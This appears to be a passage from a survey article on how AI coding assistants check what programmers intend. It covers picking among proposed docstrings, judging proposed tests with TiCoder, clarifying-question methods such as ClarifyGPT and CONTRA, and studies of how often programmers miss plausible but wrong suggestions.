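1. Return the total amount of all orders.
2. Return the amount the customer owes, leaving out cancelled orders.
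3. Return the total amount of all shipped orders.

Reading three sentences takes less effort than writing one, and the chosen sentence can stay in the file to guide later suggestions. The table gives pass@1 on DevEval, in percent.

| Model | Inferred docstring, no check | With a pick | With a pick and small edits | True docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 26.34 | 27.75 | 29.15 | 32.29 |
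| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 27.81 | 28.65 | 30.72 | 35.18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion | 29.48 | 30.05 | 31.71 | 34.27 |

Picking raised the share of correct functions by about one percentage point on average, and picking and editing together raised it by about 2.6 points. At ten seconds per function, a developer would spend about 17 minutes on 100 functions to get two or three more correct.

In this test, software made the choices in place of developers. It picked the candidate closest in meaning to the function's true docstring, then corrected one to three words that named arguments or return values. To check the picks, five experts chose among the same candidates for 100 functions, and the software agreed with the majority in 81% of cases. However, the experts could see the finished function, which a developer wouldn't have yet.

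A real developer might gain more than the simulated one. If all three candidates described a plain sum, picking one would not help, but a real developer could type "except cancelled ones", a kind of condition the simulated edits never added. But a hurried developer might take the first candidate that sounded right.

### Judging a test

Descriptions can hide a difference that an example makes plain. TiCoder, the system behind *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, therefore shows the programmer a test:

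1. A model writes many versions of the function and many possible tests.
2. Software runs every test on every version.
3. The programmer sees the test that divides the versions most evenly, and answers that it should pass, that it should fail, or that the function isn't meant to handle such input.
4. Software discards the versions that contradict the answer, and the process can repeat.

A test's score is the size of the smaller group (versions that pass or versions that fail) divided by the size of the larger. A test that every version passes scores 0. An even split scores 1 and is best because either answer removes half the versions.

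Suppose the model writes ten versions of `total_due`. Seven add up everything, two check `status != "cancelled"`, and one checks `status == "active"`.

| Orders in the test | Proposed total | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Active, 30 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Active, 30; on hold, 5 | 35 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Active, 30; cancelled, 12 | 42 | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |

The programmer therefore sees this:

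```python
total_due([Order(30.0, "active"), Order(12.0, "cancelled")]) == 42.0
```

The programmer answers that the test should fail, which rules out all seven versions that compute a plain sum. Rejecting the wrong total was as useful as approving a correct one. In the next round, the test with the order on hold splits the remaining three versions two to one. The programmer may not have thought about orders on hold, so the test can also reveal a decision they still have to make.

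*Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning informal intent into checkable statements, gives a similar example for the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." The user rejects one test, which settles whether the result should keep duplicates.

### What test-driven checking costs and gains

In a controlled study of TiCoder, fifteen programmers from industry and academia each did three tasks, using a different kind of assistant for each. For each task, the assistant had five suggestions, four of them wrong, and the participant had to find the correct one or report that there was none. One assistant showed all five. The other two first had the participant answer questions about two tests, then removed the suggestions that contradicted the answers.

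| | No tests | Judge the test | Supply the right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Only judging tests produced a statistically significant improvement in correctness. Both kinds of checking significantly lowered the reported load. The differences in time could be due to chance, but there was no sign that answering questions about tests made the task take longer.

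Supplying an output seems to be harder than judging one. In one task, participants had to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Such a mistake removes the correct function from the candidates, so the researchers think developers must be able to skip a test.

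The researchers chose tests that caught one or two of the wrong suggestions, which a real system can't guarantee. On larger sets of problems, they replaced the programmer with software that always answered correctly. The first answer raised GPT-4's pass@1 on MBPP from 67.1% to 81.6%, and four more raised it only to 83.7%. Real programmers would gain less because they make mistakes.

The model's tests are often wrong too. In an earlier version of the system, described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test the model proposed matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the MBPP problems and 73% of those in HumanEval. So the programmer has to read each test closely, though an approved test can stay in the project and catch later mistakes.

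TiCoder also depends on the model writing versions that differ. If all ten versions of `total_due` added up every order, the test with a cancelled order would score 0, and the programmer might never see that test. This is a serious limit, because Haing and colleagues found that repeated solutions from one model nearly always agreed on requirements that the description left out. TiCoder's benchmark runs also drew 100 versions and 50 tests per problem, so the full procedure would be too slow for ghost text.

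### Asking a question

A question in words can cover rules that are awkward to test, and the answer can include a reason. In *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the model writes several solutions, and software runs them on many inputs, which it makes by varying a few examples, for instance by removing an item from a list. The model asks a question only if the outputs differ, and it writes the question by comparing the solutions. For "sort a list", it might ask whether the order should be ascending or descending.

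When ten people answered the clarifying questions in one experiment, GPT-4's pass@1 on MBPP rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The questions can be unnecessary, though, because programs can also disagree when the request is clear but one of them has a bug.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing several methods on 419 programming problems with missing details and 80 complete ones, allowing at most five questions per problem. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, in percent. A needed question is one about a detail the benchmark's makers had removed.

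| Method | Needed questions that it asked | Its questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 15.1 | 59.3 |
| A second agent reviews the decision | 20.3 | 34.3 |
| ClarifyGPT | 28.5 | 20.0 |
| CONTRA | 36.7 | 50.2 |

By default, GPT-5.5 asked few questions and missed most of the gaps. ClarifyGPT found more gaps, but four out of five of its questions were unnecessary.

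In CONTRA, the model first lists many possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps a question only if at least two of the three programs for each answer agree and the two answers lead to different results.

For `total_due`, this method would keep the question "Do cancelled orders count?" because one group returns 42 for the test above and the other returns 30. It would drop "Should I use a loop?" because both groups return the same total. Since the model has to consider both answers, the method can expose an alternative that repeated attempts would never produce. However, checking each question takes six programs, and CONTRA still missed almost two thirds of the needed questions.

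### Whether models ask without help

The problems in that test come from *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose annotators deleted one to three details from each of 419 complete problem descriptions. The problems needed 1.65 clarifying questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, or 0.24 with longer reasoning. Pass@1 was 8 to 20 percentage points lower than with the complete descriptions, depending on the model.

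The models were best at asking about units and rounding. They were much worse at asking which items belong in a collection, the kind of detail missing from `total_due`. The five models tested without extended reasoning each asked the right question in at most 16.7% of those cases. This may be because a missing unit is obvious, while "add up the orders" reads like a complete request.

Coding agents also tend to go ahead without asking. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as agents on shortened descriptions of 500 real software problems. The models generally asked nothing unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to consult a simulated user, they solved up to 74% more problems than without one. When asking was optional, only Claude Sonnet 4 (89%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (84%) were reasonably accurate at telling the shortened descriptions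 from the full ones.

More recent models gain a great deal from asking questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and used a language model to simulate the client. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the full requirements at the start. Asking questions thus recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points that Luna lost without the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models allowed to ask questions, at 67%. The instructions told the agents to ask about critical details, so an agent without such instructions might do worse.

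Even when the client's answers had fully explained a requirement missing from the original request, the models later described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

Training can reduce the number of questions a model needs to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards a model for questions that matter to the task and that a user can answer. The resulting model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Three questions may be reasonable before an agent starts a job that would take a person hours, but a programmer who only wants the body of `total_due` could probably write it in the time it takes to answer them.

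### Whether programmers catch a wrong guess

Completion models produce no clarifying questions, so the programmer has to find mistakes by reading the suggestion. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied how this checking fits into programming by recording 21 programmers using Copilot on set tasks. Each programmer then watched their recording and labelled what they had been doing in each segment, such as writing new code, writing a prompt or checking a suggestion. This gave 3,137 labelled segments covering 1,096 suggestions.

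Writing prompts took the programmers nearly as long as writing new code. They also spent time checking suggestions, often after accepting them with Tab. Some accepted a suggestion to read it in the editor's usual colours instead of grey. Others accepted several lines in a row and then checked them together. When Mozannar and colleagues counted this later work, their estimate of the time programmers spent on suggestions was nearly double that of existing measures.

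Programmers therefore often accept a suggestion intending to look at it later. A programmer could accept the plain sum for `total_due`, then turn to `send_invoice` and forget to check it. The labels come from the programmers' own recollection, but the editor's logs could not have shown an intention to check later.

Developers often misjudge suggestions even when checking them is their only task. In the TiCoder study, participants who had no tests to judge made the right decision only 40% of the time. On one task, three of them each chose a different wrong suggestion. One had run none of the code, and the other two had written tests that didn't reveal the bug. Across the study, people who took longer were no more likely to be right (the correlation was 0.016). Four of every five suggestions were wrong, which made the task harder than judging ordinary ghost text, but participants also knew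 they were looking for mistakes.

Programmers can also become more confident while their code gets worse. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, five tasks that involved security, such as encrypting text or adding a record to a database. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

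The group with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks, and was also more likely to believe its code was secure. Participants who described the task in detail or gave the assistant a function's first line to complete got more secure code. Feeding the assistant's earlier output back as a new prompt could repeat or magnify a security problem. Code completion feeds output back automatically, because accepted code becomes part of the next prompt.

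The comparison group was small, and experienced developers might have been more careful. The assistant was in a separate window, so participants had to copy its code over, which takes more deliberate effort than pressing Tab. People also trusted faulty code before AI assistants existed. Perry and colleagues cite a study that found code copied from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in 15.4% of the Android apps it examined, and 97.9% of those apps had security weaknesses.

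All three experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the rates of faulty code may no longer hold. Programmers may not have become better at finding the mistakes that remain, because a reader who seldom finds one has less reason to look closely.

### Why a plausible mistake costs more

If the ghost text for `total_due` is `return len(orders)`, a programmer who expects a sum of money sees a count and rejects it within a second or two. The plain sum `return sum(order.amount for order in orders)` is harder to reject, because it runs without error and looks like what they were about to write. They have to notice that a condition is missing.

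The average time lost to a wrong suggestion is the time spent reading it, plus the chance of missing the mistake multiplied by the time needed to find and repair it later. The following numbers are invented, and they assume that finding and repairing the mistake takes an hour once invoices have gone out.

| Wrong suggestion | Reading time | Chance of missing it | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return len(orders)` | 2 seconds | 1% | 2 + 0.01 × 3,600 = 38 seconds |
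| Plain sum | 10 seconds | 40% | 10 + 0.40 × 3,600 = 1,450 seconds |

The plain sum does almost forty times as much harm, and nearly all of the difference comes from the chance that the programmer misses it. A model that makes fewer obvious mistakes but just as many plausible ones therefore helps programmers less than its higher pass@1 suggests.

An unnoticed assumption also becomes harder to correct as later work builds on it. Fang and colleagues give this as a reason to ask questions early. If the programmer accepts the plain sum, later functions, docstrings and tests may all build on it, and a colleague who suspects a mistake would find that they all agree with it.

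### When a question is worth the interruption

A question is worth asking if answering it takes less time than it saves on average. The time saved is roughly the chance that the model guesses wrong, times the chance that the programmer would miss the mistake, times how long the mistake would take to fix.

Asking a question before completing a line that the programmer has already begun saves very little time. If the model has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, the programmer has a 2% chance of missing the error, and the repair takes a minute, a question saves 0.3 × 0.02 × 60 = 0.36 seconds on average. If answering takes ten seconds, the programmer loses time overall, and someone who saw 200 such suggestions a day would spend more than half an hour answering questions.

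In the earlier example, a body for `total_due` without cancelled orders had a 28% chance of being the wrong guess. Given the 40% chance of missing the mistake and the hour needed to repair it, a question saves an average of 0.28 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 403 seconds, about forty times the ten seconds it takes. With these values, such a question saves more time than it takes whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 0.7%. If only one question in five concerns a real gap, as with ClarifyGPT and GPT-5.5, the threshold rises to 3.5%.

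The calculation overstates the benefit of questions because it counts only the time spent answering. An interruption can also make programmers lose their train of thought, especially in acceleration, when they already know what to write. If a tool asks too often, they may answer without thinking or switch the feature off. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing a few targeted questions with approval of every test, to measure the trade-off between interruptions and unresolved mistakes.

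The length of a suggestion is only a rough guide to whether it is worth checking the programmer's intent. The body of `total_due` is a single statement, but it determines which orders count towards the amount due, while a twenty-line function that copies fields from one object to another may involve no real decision. A better sign is whether the programmer has already typed the part that settles the behaviour. Little remains to ask after `return sum(order.amount for order in orders if order.status !=`, but after `def total_due(orders):` the programmer has not yet indicated which orders to include.

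An editor can also check intent without stopping the programmer from typing. After the first line of an empty function, it could show a one-line docstring as ghost text before suggesting any code, such as "Return the amount due, leaving out cancelled orders." Pressing Tab would confirm the rule and put it in the file, and typing something else would correct it. This would interrupt the programmer less than a dialogue box, and a programmer may spot a wrong rule more easily in a sentence than notice a missing condition in code. But if the docstring were wrong and the programmer pressed Tab twice without reading, the file would contain a wrong docstring and a function that matched it.
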